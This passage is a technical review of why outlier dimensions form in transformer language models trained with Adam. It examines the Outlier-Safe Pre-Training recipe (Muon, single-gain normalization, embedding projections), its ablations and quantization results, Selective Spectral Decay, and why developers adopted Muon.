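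The first training step changed only the prediction matrix. The weight at coordinate 275 went down for about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, mostly ones that often follow "the", and went up for the others. Those 9,000 include many of the most common tokens, so in running text the average weight of the next token was now negative. On the second step, the feed-forward neurons learned to push their inputs towards common next tokens, which meant pushing coordinate 275 down. Each neuron pushed only slightly, but about half of the 33,792 neurons respond to any given input, and together they moved the coordinate further down for nearly all inputs. At the next update to the prediction matrix, the coordinate was therefore negative almost everywhere, whatever the previous word, and the cycle repeated with a much stronger signal.

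This loop would run under SGD too, so it doesn't by itself explain a preference for coordinate axes. Adam plausibly adds that preference. Under Adam, even a tiny gradient moves a weight by nearly the full learning rate if its sign stays the same, but not if the sign keeps flipping. Once a coordinate has the same sign for nearly all inputs, the gradients of the weights attached to it are likely to be unusually consistent, so Adam would move those weights faster than their neighbours. Adam scales the update for each stored weight separately, so this would favour individual coordinates over directions at an angle to them. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but repeating the run with SGD from the same starting weights would show whether coordinate 275 still stands out.

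### Why some large coordinates collapse

A coordinate that is large early in training can still shrink later. In Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates held 55 percent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training. The coordinates ranked just behind them shrank one after another over more than 100,000 steps. The top three gained 2.9 times as much as the other coordinates lost, so those losses can't account for all of their growth.

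The maintaining force can't explain which coordinates survive. Coordinates that later collapsed had about the same force after Adam's rescaling as those that survived, and one survivor had a negative force on text outside the training data. Across different seeds of two smaller Pythia models, McClendon and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of survivors and how much attention the sink token receives. They leave the question open.

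McClendon and colleagues ran their tests of disturbing a model and continuing its training only on the 51-million-parameter model, where the large coordinates still form a continuous range of sizes. In the fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and the same disturbance might have a different effect. Every model in the study was also trained with Adam or AdamW, with no SGD or Muon run for comparison. McClendon and colleagues can therefore show that Adam's rescaling keeps the coordinates that Adam enlarged from shrinking, but not whether another optimizer would have grown a similar group in some other way.

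## Preventing outliers in a trillion-token training run

If the symmetry argument is right, outlier dimensions should not form when nothing in a model's training depends on the axes of the residual stream. Park and colleagues' training recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP), comes close to meeting this condition. They used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model with the Llama architecture on a trillion tokens, an amount they consider typical of production models.

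The finished model also had to run in existing software, which excluded gated attention and blocks without normalization. Training had to cost about as much as with Adam, which excluded SOAP and Shampoo.

### One change for each source of asymmetry

Muon replaces Adam for the weight matrices inside the layers, because its updates rotate with the residual stream and Adam's don't. Shampoo's updates do too, and Muon amounts to a cheap version of Shampoo. If Shampoo used only the current gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ and no stabilizing constant, its update would be

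$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top = UV^\top,$$

which is Muon's rule. On a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips, training ran at 4.07 million tokens per second with Adam, 3.99 million with Muon and 3.07 million with Shampoo. Muon therefore adds about 2 percent to the training time, or some 80 minutes to a trillion-token run of just under three days. With SOAP, compiling the training program alone took at least three hours.

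Park and colleagues also calculate that Muon needs 33 percent less memory than Adam. A layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights. Adam stores each weight and two running averages, which takes $36d^2$ numbers, while Muon stores each weight and one average, which takes $24d^2$. This count excludes the embeddings, which still need both averages because the recipe trains them with Adam.

Single-Scale RMSNorm replaces the separate gains for each coordinate with a single learned number $\gamma$:

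$$\text{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\|x\|_2}$$

Since $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt d\;\text{RMS}(x)$, this is the single-gain RMSNorm that Elhage and colleagues used in 2023, with a factor of $\sqrt d$ moved into the gain. Software written for the usual RMSNorm can run it by setting all $d$ gains to the same value. A layer with no learned gain would be equally symmetric, but in early experiments one fixed scale made the activations so small that learning was slow, and another made training unstable later.

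The embeddings needed a separate solution. Orthogonalizing their large matrices would have cost another 6 percent of training speed, and the developers of Muon had found that models learn better with Adam there. But Adam-trained embeddings would bring the preferred axes back at the stream's entrance, and an Adam-trained unembedding matrix would do the same at the exit, where it turns the stream into predictions. Park and colleagues therefore put a learned square matrix, the embedding projection, at each end. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $u_k$ the output vector of a possible next token $k$, then

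$$h_0 = P\,e_t, \qquad \text{score}_k = u_k^\top P'\,\text{Norm}(h_L).$$

$P$ and $P'$ both start out orthogonal. $P$ then spreads an outlier coordinate in the embedding table over many coordinates of the residual stream. After training, one can multiply $P$ into the embedding table and $P'$ into the unembedding matrix, which returns the model to its standard form.

The projections also restore the symmetry exactly. To rotate the stream by $R$, we replace $P$ by $RP$ and $P'$ by $P'R^\top$, and leave $e_t$ and $u_k$ alone. The numbers that Adam updates don't change, so neither do its steps. The recipe uses Adam only for the embeddings and treats the projections like its other matrices. If the projections' orthogonal starting values are drawn uniformly at random, as is usual, every rotated version of the model is equally likely. Apart from rounding, nothing then favours the axes, and excess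 kurtosis in the stream should be close to 0 whatever the model learns.

### Six runs on 100 billion tokens

Before the long run, Park and colleagues trained six versions of the model on 100 billion tokens each. The table lists what still favours the stream's axes in each version. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice tests, though two require the model to write an answer. "At 4 bits" means the researchers rounded weights, activations and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to 4 bits, with no further correction.

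| Version | What still favours the axes | Excess kurtosis | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam everywhere, separate gains | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Adam on the embeddings, separate gains | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon throughout | Separate gains | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, projection | Separate gains | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
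| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single gain | Adam on the embeddings | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Full recipe | Nothing known | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

The last row is the best confirmation of the symmetry argument in a language model of this size. The argument yields a definite prediction only for the full recipe, and that prediction holds. The model also performs about as well as the one trained with Adam when neither is quantized.

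### Muon alone does not remove the privileged basis

Muon's updates don't privilege any basis, but the models Park and colleagues trained with it still had privileged bases, although they write that Muon eliminates them. Replacing Adam with Muon inside the layers lowered excess kurtosis by only 13 percent, and using Muon for the embeddings as well still left it at 361. They concluded from their plots of activations that changing the optimizer was insufficient.

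The 13 percent drop probably understates Muon's effect, because both kurtosis values may be close to the maximum that the model's width allows. The paper's plots show about 2,000 coordinates. If kurtosis was computed within each token's vector, which the paper doesn't specify, a single coordinate would have to hold about 95 percent of the vector's squared length to produce a value of 1,819, and almost 90 percent to produce 1,575. The ratio of the outlier's squared size to that of all the other coordinates combined would then have more than halved between the two runs, a change that has little effect on kurtosis this close to its maximum.

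The separate gains seem to matter more than Adam's treatment of the embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 67 when Adam on the embeddings was the only remaining asymmetry. When the gains were the only one, it was 361 if Muon trained the embeddings directly and 703 if a projection shielded the stream from them. According to the symmetry argument, these last two runs should behave alike, since the same thing breaks the symmetry in both. Because they differ twofold, and Park and colleagues report only one run per version, no single value should be given much weight. The paper also doesn't specify how the gains were updated, and Muon is a rule for matrices, while the gains are vectors. If they were updated with Adam, some of its influence remains even in the run called "Muon throughout".

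Kaul and colleagues found a kurtosis of 381 when they combined OrthoAdam with separate gains, which fits the claim that gains can produce outliers under a rotation-equivariant optimizer. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers form anywhere in the network, they spread through all of it. The symmetry argument gives a reason to expect this, since a rotation-equivariant optimizer doesn't undo an existing alignment.

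In the OrthoAdam experiments by Kaul and colleagues, a model with a single gain and ordinary softmax kept a kurtosis of 323, although nothing in it should have favoured the axes. The OSP model, trained with the full recipe, also uses ordinary softmax, but its excess kurtosis is almost zero. If the two groups measured kurtosis in comparable ways, softmax is therefore a less likely explanation than something specific to the OrthoAdam setup, such as weights that OrthoAdam didn't rotate.

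The ablation is missing two runs. A run with Muon throughout, a single gain and no projections would test the symmetry argument, and it should also give an excess kurtosis near 0. A run with Adam, a single gain and projections would show whether Muon is needed. Outliers would probably remain in that run, given the results of Elhage and colleagues, because Adam would still single out the coordinate axes in every layer, but this ablation doesn't establish that.

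### The trillion-token model

Park and colleagues trained one model with the full OSP recipe and a standard one with Adam, each on a trillion tokens. The OSP model's kurtosis stayed low throughout. The values of 0.04 and 1,818.56 in the abstract come from the shorter runs. After plain rounding to 4 bits, the OSP model averaged 35.7 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for the Adam model. Twelve open models of similar size from other developers scored between 26.2 and 29.3.

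A score of 26.5 is no better than guessing, which would average about 25 over the ten benchmarks. Four of them offer four answer choices, CommonsenseQA offers five, SIQA three, and PIQA and WinoGrande two. On GSM8K and TriviaQA the model has to write the answer itself, so guessing scores zero.

4-bit rounding also hurt the OSP model, which scored 44.4 at full precision and lost almost half of its margin over guessing. Its accuracy fell from 22.4 to 7.8 percent on TriviaQA and from 55.8 to 49.8 percent on WinoGrande, where 49.8 is chance level. It is much more robust than the other models, but few people would want to use it after rounding without further correction.

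The Adam model was slightly better at full precision, averaging 45.9 and leading on nine of the ten benchmarks. Park and colleagues reasonably describe their model's performance as comparable to that of open models trained with Adam, but the two versions had been practically level after 100 billion tokens. With one run of each, we can't tell whether OSP slightly reduces performance only in long training or whether the later gap is due to chance. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reasonably argues that a slightly worse model may still be the better choice for deployment if it is much easier to quantize. It also cautions that the optimizer's contribution must be separated from that of the architecture, which the trillion-token comparison can't do because Park and colleagues made all three changes at once.

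### After methods that rotate the activations

Engineers rarely round a model to 4 bits without correction. Several established methods rotate the activations before rounding and compensate in the weights, using either fixed rotations (QuaRot) or learned ones (SpinQuant). GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that their errors partly offset each other. Park and colleagues applied these methods to both their models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text at 4 bits.

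| Method | Adam | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Rotation inside the feed-forward layers only | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| GPTQ | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

With plain rounding, the perplexity of the Adam model is more than 300 times that of the OSP model, but with SpinQuant it is only 9 percent higher. Training without outliers therefore brings a modest improvement when a good rotation method is used. The success of rotations with the Adam model also confirms that large values harm quantization mainly because they are aligned with single coordinates, and much less because of their size.

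The recipe still has a practical advantage. The OSP model quantized with GPTQ, which uses no rotation, reached 14.29, slightly better than the Adam model with learned rotations. Developers who control the training can therefore use a simpler quantization procedure afterwards, while people who download a finished model still need the rotations.

The advantage also depends on how coarsely the activations are quantized. In the ablation, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the Adam model scored 39.7 and the full-recipe model 40.6. The collapse to chance level happened only when the activations were also at 4 bits.

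### Low kurtosis doesn't guarantee easy quantization

In the ablation, the model trained with Muon throughout had less than a quarter of the kurtosis of the Muon model with Adam-trained embeddings, yet it did worse at 4 bits, a result that Park and colleagues don't discuss. It scored 26.3 against 29.0, and its perplexity was about 800,000 against 10,000. When they rotated the activations inside the feed-forward layers, the model with Adam-trained embeddings recovered to 38.4, almost the 38.9 of the full recipe, although its excess kurtosis was 1,575. The model trained with Adam throughout had a similar kurtosis and stayed at 26.9. Muon clearly made quantization easier here, but kurtosis doesn't explain how.

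In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) examined the connection more systematically. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers until all versions of a given size had the same loss, then rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits. Muon consistently produced the lowest max-to-median ratio, and Shampoo the highest. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three tests after rounding was 63.9 percent with Shampoo, 62.5 with AdamW and 47.8 with Muon, although a lower ratio is usually expected to make rounding less harmful. In the models with 760 million parameters, neither kurtosis nor the max-to-median ratio was closely related to accuracy after rounding.

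Their explanation is that errors accumulate. Let $\Delta h_\ell$ be the difference that rounding makes to the activations after module $\ell$. Vlassis and colleagues write it as $a_\ell + b_\ell$, where $a_\ell$ is the error that arrives from earlier modules and passes through this one, and $b_\ell$ is the error from rounding this module. The relative squared error then has three parts:

$$\frac{\|\Delta h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} = \frac{\|a_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} + \frac{\|b_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} + \frac{2\langle a_\ell, b_\ell\rangle}{\|h_\ell\|^2}$$

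Outliers increase the new error $b_\ell$, but we can infer little from them about how strongly a module magnifies the error it receives, or whether the old and new errors cancel or add up. Even if each layer is rounded accurately, the error can be large after 25 layers if every layer amplifies the error it receives.

This doesn't refute the recipe, because Vlassis and colleagues didn't use it. Their architecture normalizes queries and keys, and none of their models had embedding projections. They also rounded each row of a matrix with its own scale factor. If the rows of the activation matrix are tokens, as they usually are, a massive activation at the first token spoils the rounding of only that token. This may be why 4-bit rounding ruined Park and colleagues' Adam model but not Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW model. Still, the study undermines the inference from "fewer outliers" to "easier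 to quantize" and shows that Muon by itself can make matters considerably worse.

Some of the remaining trouble probably lies in the feed-forward layers, which the recipe doesn't touch. Llama-style models compute

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = (xW_{up}) \odot \text{Swish}(xW_{gate}),$$

where Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked outliers while training models in a 4-bit number format. They found that the weights of $W_{up}$ and $W_{gate}$ that belong to the same neuron become more and more alike during training. The neuron then multiplies a number roughly by itself, so an intermediate value of 10 becomes 100.

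These large values appear in the coordinates of individual neurons, where there is no rotation symmetry for an optimizer to preserve. Rotating only the activations inside the feed-forward layers lowered the OSP model's 4-bit perplexity from 45.9 to 19.3, which fits this account. Plain rounding had given a perplexity of 19.6 in the shorter ablation run, so the model seems to have become harder to round as training went on, even though its kurtosis stayed low. Growing alignment between the two weight matrices could cause that, but nobody has checked it in this model.

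### Attention sinks without outliers

An outlier-free model can also be used to test the idea that attention sinks cause outliers. Park and colleagues looked for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the Adam model, they found them mostly at delimiters, as Bondarenko and colleagues had in BERT. The OSP model had none, but its attention heads still concentrated on the first tokens of the text.

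The two models produce this pattern differently. A head's score for a pair of tokens is, up to a scale factor, the sum $\sum_i q_i k_i$ over the coordinates of the query and the key. In the Adam model's sink heads, a few coordinates had very large values in both vectors and dominated the sum. The OSP model spread the values over many coordinates. A single product of 11.5 gives the same score as 115 products of 0.1, so a head can separate the sink from the other tokens without any extreme coordinate.

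The attention scores in the Adam model were also mostly strongly negative for tokens that received little attention, while in the OSP model the sink's positive scores and the other tokens' negative scores were about balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 5.75 for the sink and −5.75 for the rest give exactly the same weights as 0 and −11.5. Concentrating attention requires a wide gap between scores in either case. Dong and colleagues observed the largest score before softmax rise from 4 to 10 during training in a model with ordinary attention, while the attention weights became more concentrated.

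Park and colleagues conclude that sinks don't inherently cause massive activations, and that models use very negative scores only when training already favours concentrating values in a few coordinates. Their evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that sinks don't need large values in *single coordinates*. They present the analysis as preliminary and don't report the lengths of the sink tokens' vectors. If they computed the standard deviation over all tokens, a first-token vector a hundred times longer than the others would have exceeded their threshold even if its length were spread over many coordinates, so the training recipe must have kept it short. If they computed it separately for each token, they could have missed such a vector. Chen and colleagues' gradient account is about this length, so it would be worth measuring in the published OSP model.

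### Open points about the recipe

Park and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. They tested only one model size, 1.4 billion parameters, and planned to test 3 and 7 billion next, sizes that developers often choose for phones. They compared Muon with few other optimizers because compiling the training program often took more than an hour.

The Adam baseline may also have been trained at too high a learning rate. The paper gives 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. If the first number is not a misprint, it is five times the rate at which He and colleagues already saw strong outliers in models of similar size. They found that outliers shrink at lower learning rates, and Vlassis and colleagues saw the max-to-median ratio rise with the learning rate under every optimizer they tried. With a lower rate, the baseline might have had smaller outliers and quantized better, although the twelve open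 models, which surely used a range of settings, did no better at 4 bits.

Park and colleagues overstate two claims to be first. They describe their model as the first of production scale without outliers, but *$\mu$nit Scaling* (2025), a paper on training in 8-bit floating-point numbers, appeared four months earlier. It reports models with 1 to 13 billion parameters that had no outliers in the inputs to their attention and feed-forward blocks, though it doesn't identify why. Park and colleagues also write that nobody had yet explored Muon at the scale of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. But Liu and colleagues had already scaled Muon to large models in February 2025 by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates, as *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) recounts. Developers of frontier models have since adopted Muon or variants of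 it, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026).

Another test of the theory may not require training a new model. The research group has published its models on Hugging Face, and the name of one weight file, dmis-lab's *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm / model.safetensors*, indicates a model trained with Shampoo and a single gain on 100 billion tokens. The paper's ablation doesn't include this combination. If Adam trained the model's embeddings, as in the default recipe, its kurtosis should be close to the corresponding Muon model's 67. A much higher value would mean that the choice between rotation-equivariant optimizers matters in a way the symmetry argument doesn't capture.

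## How much later training choices owe to the Adam explanation

The Adam explanation grew out of an engineering problem. Elhage and colleagues open their 2023 note with Dettmers's results on outliers and borrow his first definition of one. Dettmers wanted to run large models in 8 bits despite the outliers, while Elhage and colleagues asked why the values lie on coordinate axes, a question they describe as "only obvious with a bit of a deeper mathematical model for Transformers". Engineers now cite their answer to justify changes to training, though most of them cite it for choices they could have made without it.

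### Who took what from the 2023 note

Caples and Neuhaus took the most from the note, which they call their "primary motivator". Their hypothesis about Adam, the idea of testing it with SGD, and the kurtosis measure all come from it.

He and colleagues came to the optimizer by a different route. They wanted models that are easier to quantize, found that smaller learning rates and a larger $\epsilon$ reduced outliers, and then looked for a more drastic way to reduce Adam's adaptivity. The SOAP paper had just shown that Shampoo amounts to running Adafactor in rotated axes, so they could change the axes and keep the rest of the optimizer. They cite the 2023 note for the normalization swap, an earlier variant of their kurtosis measure, and the random rotations, in each case to support something they had tested or defined themselves. Their kurtosis measure differs from the note's because they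 averaged over tokens first, to connect kurtosis with token similarity.

Kaul and colleagues mention the note only once, in their related work section, where they cite it for ruling out numerical precision as the cause but leave out its Adam explanation. Yet their own experiments follow nearly the same steps. They replaced LayerNorm with a single-gain RMSNorm, saw that outliers remained, and suspected the optimizer because it keeps its averages in the same axes as the weights. They also computed kurtosis token by token, as was done in the note. Citations can't show whether the note shaped these experiments or whether Kaul and colleagues chose them independently by considering which steps of training depend on the axes.

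Only Park and colleagues gave the explanation as their reason for a full training recipe. They cite the 2023 note, Caples and Neuhaus and two other papers for the view that the optimizer, more than the architecture, may be the primary cause of outliers, and they replace Adam for that reason. They credit the kurtosis measure to He and colleagues and to Caples and Neuhaus, so they got it second-hand. The symmetry argument explains why the parts of the recipe belong together, but the parts themselves came from elsewhere. The single gain modifies an earlier RMSNorm without learned weights, whose developers valued it for saving computation, and the embedding projections adapt rotations that engineers were already applying to finished models.

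### Selective Spectral Decay

In *S2D* (February 2026), Chavan, Lele and colleagues use the Adam evidence to justify their recipe for removing outliers from models that already have them. They consider the objection that models might need outliers, in which case suppressing them would do damage. In response, they cite the SGD comparison by Caples and Neuhaus, the random rotations of Elhage and colleagues, and the results of He and colleagues on adaptivity, and conclude that the extreme sizes are accidents of training.

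They cite the literature carelessly. Their reference list appears to include the same LessWrong post twice, under two different sets of authors, both wrong. They also say Dettmers found outliers 150,000 times larger than ordinary activations, but he counted about 150,000 outlying values in one sequence.

Their method, Selective Spectral Decay, is a targeted form of weight decay for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new task. Write a weight matrix as $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where each singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength with which the matrix connects an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$. The method adds a penalty to the loss:

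$$\frac{\lambda}{n+1}\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,n+1}, \qquad \text{with gradient}\quad \lambda\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,n}\,u_i v_i^\top$$

With $n = 1$ this is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every singular value by the same fraction. Chavan and colleagues use $n = 2$, which makes the fraction proportional to $\sigma_i$, so the fraction is ten times as large for a singular value of 10 as for a singular value of 1.

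The method applies the penalty only where it seems needed. The output of neuron $i$ is a sum of contributions $\sigma_r u_{ir}(v_r^\top x)$, one for each singular value. For the largest activation in a layer, the method computes what share of the summed absolute contributions comes from the top one, two or three singular values. If that share reaches 95 percent, it penalizes only those singular values. It repeats the decomposition only every 100 steps to save time. The selection is essential. In one test on image classification at 4 bits, accuracy was 65.6 percent with plain fine-tuning, 73.0 percent with the selective penalty, and 40.1 percent with the same penalty without selection.

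Chavan and colleagues, who worked mainly with vision models, compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image encoders with the same architecture and increasingly extensive training. In the fifth layer, the largest singular value was 3.1, 4.9 and 10.8 respectively, and the top component's share of the largest activation was 5, 3 and 93 percent. They attribute the increase to prolonged training with AdamW. However, the three models differ in their data and training objectives, and none was pretrained with another optimizer, so the comparison can't show that AdamW was responsible.

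The results for the penalty are more convincing. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2 on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, with AdamW alone and with AdamW plus the penalty.

| SigLIP2 after fine-tuning | AdamW | AdamW with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation, layer 5 | 176 | 60 |
| Largest activation, layer 9 | 1,166 | 615 |
| Accuracy at full precision | 85.0 | 85.0 |
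| Accuracy at 4 bits, best quantization method | 65.6 | 73.0 |
| Accuracy at 5 bits, RepQ-ViT method | 46.0 | 78.0 |

The gains elsewhere are less clear. On a test of questions about images, the penalty raised a vision-language model's 4-bit accuracy from 35.3 to 40.1 percent, but it raised full-precision accuracy even more, from 47.6 to 55.4. Quantization therefore lowered accuracy more in the treated model than in the untreated one. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, 8-bit accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24.0 to 26.2 percent, while full-precision accuracy fell by one point.

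The evidence about Adam applies only loosely to this method. Chavan and colleagues measured the output of the first matrix in a feed-forward layer, where each coordinate belongs to one neuron and has a special role under any optimizer, while the experiments on Adam and SGD concerned the residual stream. Singular values also don't change when the residual stream is rotated, so the penalty would shrink them whether or not Adam had caused their growth.

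Large singular values can't be the whole cause of the outliers either, although Chavan and colleagues call them the root cause. Leaving aside the layer's bias, no activation can exceed the largest singular value times the length of the input. In layer 9 the largest singular value was 7.9 and the activation was 1,166, so the input's length was at least 148. LayerNorm without gains or biases gives a vector of 768 coordinates a length of at most 28. Something had therefore already enlarged the input at least fivefold, most likely LayerNorm's gains or biases. After the penalty halved the singular value to 3.96, the activation was 615, which still requires an input length of at least 155.

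### Why developers adopted Muon

Muon is the most consequential change of optimizer discussed here, and it spread for reasons of speed, cost and convenience that have little to do with outliers. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, present it as an optimizer for the hidden layers of neural networks. They report that it cut the record time for reaching 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 processor, improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35, and matched the largest GPT-2 model with $175 worth of computing. They also report that it improves sample efficiency by more than 30 percent, so a model needs less data to reach the same quality. Users normally have to tune only the learning rate and weight decay, and Muon is reported to work especially well with large batches.

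Moonshot, the company behind the open models Moonlight and Kimi K2, adapted Muon for large language models. One of its changes shows how much convenience mattered. For a weight matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, Muon's update has $\min(A,B)$ singular values, all equal to 1. The squares of its $AB$ entries therefore add up to $\min(A,B)$, and a typical entry has size

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}.$$

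Larger matrices thus receive smaller changes per weight. Moonshot multiplies the learning rate by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, so the typical change in every matrix is 0.2 times the original learning rate, about the size of AdamW's. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that offers this variant, developers can then use Muon with the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW.

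The adjustment uses a single number per matrix, so the update still rotates with the residual stream. But Moonshot wanted to make Muon a drop-in replacement for AdamW. According to a Hugging Face forum post, *First instalment the Muon Optimizer tutorial series*, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip.

Independent tests suggest that performance alone was enough reason to prefer Muon, without a theory of outliers. Vlassis and colleagues tuned six optimizers separately and found Muon best at full precision for every model size from 350 million parameters upwards. At 1.5 billion parameters, where they compared only three optimizers, average accuracy was 69.2 percent with Muon, 68.2 with Shampoo and 67.9 with AdamW.

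### Outliers in models trained with Muon

Developers mostly chose Muon for its speed, so their models offer a test of whether it also reduces outliers. The table compares the 2025 ablation with three other sets of measurements.

| Study | Training | Measure | Muon compared with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Language model from scratch, usual gains, Adam for the embeddings | Excess kurtosis | 13 percent lower |
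| Vlassis and colleagues | Language models from scratch | Max-to-median ratio before the prediction layer | Lower at every size reported |
| *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) | Fine-tuned language models | Kurtosis of activation channels | Lower on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, tied on two |
| Chavan and colleagues | Fine-tuned SigLIP2, pretrained with AdamW | Largest activation in a feed-forward layer | Large outliers remain |

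The two fine-tuning studies provide little evidence about what Muon does from the start of training, because a short run begins with whatever outliers the earlier training left. Their results are consistent with Caples's guess that an existing alignment would survive a switch to an optimizer without preferred axes. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, the models fine-tuned with Muon also lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization on six of the eight benchmarks. On one of those six, their kurtosis was slightly higher than Adam's, so kurtosis only partly predicted the loss.

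Vlassis and colleagues provide the only independent check on models trained from scratch. Like the ablation, they find that Muon lowers outliers, but they also find the highest ratio with Shampoo, which the Adam explanation does not easily explain. Shampoo's updates rotate with the residual stream as Muon's do, so if Adam's dependence on the axes were the main influence on this ratio, both optimizers should have had lower ratios than AdamW.

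Per-coordinate gains could have preserved some outliers under every optimizer, but they don't explain why Shampoo did worse than AdamW. Where the ratio was measured may explain more. Vlassis et al. measured it just before the final prediction layer, where He et al. found that extreme outliers are rare. He et al. also found that kurtosis there was similar in their standard and Outlier Protected models, even where earlier layers differed enormously. A ratio measured there may therefore miss most of the outliers that the Adam explanation is about. Measuring every layer of the same six sets of models would show whether Shampoo really is an exception.

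### Whether engineers would have got there anyway

Speed tests led developers to Muon without the Adam explanation. It is harder to say whether quantization tests alone would have led to the rest of Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, but the ablation by Park and colleagues suggests that they could have. The average 4-bit score rose when Muon replaced Adam, again with a single normalization gain, and again with the embedding projections. A team that tried these changes in this order and kept whatever helped would have arrived at the full recipe without knowing about privileged bases. The ideas were also already known, since researchers studying BERT had blamed the normalization gains for outliers and engineers were using rotations in quantization.

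This argument assumes that the team would have tried these three changes out of the many possible ones, with each trial using 100 billion tokens of training, and that the first step would have looked promising. But in the architecture that Vlassis and colleagues used, Muon fell far behind AdamW at 4 bits, so a team that tested only the optimizer would have dropped Muon as a way to make quantization easier. The symmetry argument gives a reason to persist, because it implies that changing the optimizer can fail as long as the gains and the embeddings still favour the axes. It also predicts an excess kurtosis of 0 for the complete recipe, a prediction that trial and error would not provide.

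The explanation probably helped Park and colleagues decide what to combine, while He and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues could probably have found their remedies through their own tests. Chavan and colleagues needed it only as reassurance that outliers are safe to remove. The explanation may now also be having an indirect influence. *Survey of Optimizers* takes the results of Outlier-Safe Pre-Training as a reason to judge optimizers by outlier statistics and ease of quantization, as well as loss, training time, memory use and stability in low-precision training. Developers can apply these criteria without having a view on what causes outliers.

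Dated records of each team's experiments and reading would be the best evidence about the training recipes themselves. They would show whether a team had the Adam explanation in mind before it ran its ablations or used it afterwards to interpret them. Park and colleagues have published their code and pretrained models, so part of this history may be recoverable.

The weights of open models offer evidence of why developers adopted Muon. Developers who switch for speed have no reason to change the normalization layers, but those who want to remove the preferred axes have a strong reason to replace the separate gains with a single one and to shield the residual stream from embeddings trained with Adam. Anyone can check whether the gains within each layer are equal, because the weight files include them. If nearly all models trained with Muon have separate gains, their developers took the faster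 optimizer without acting on the Adam explanation.
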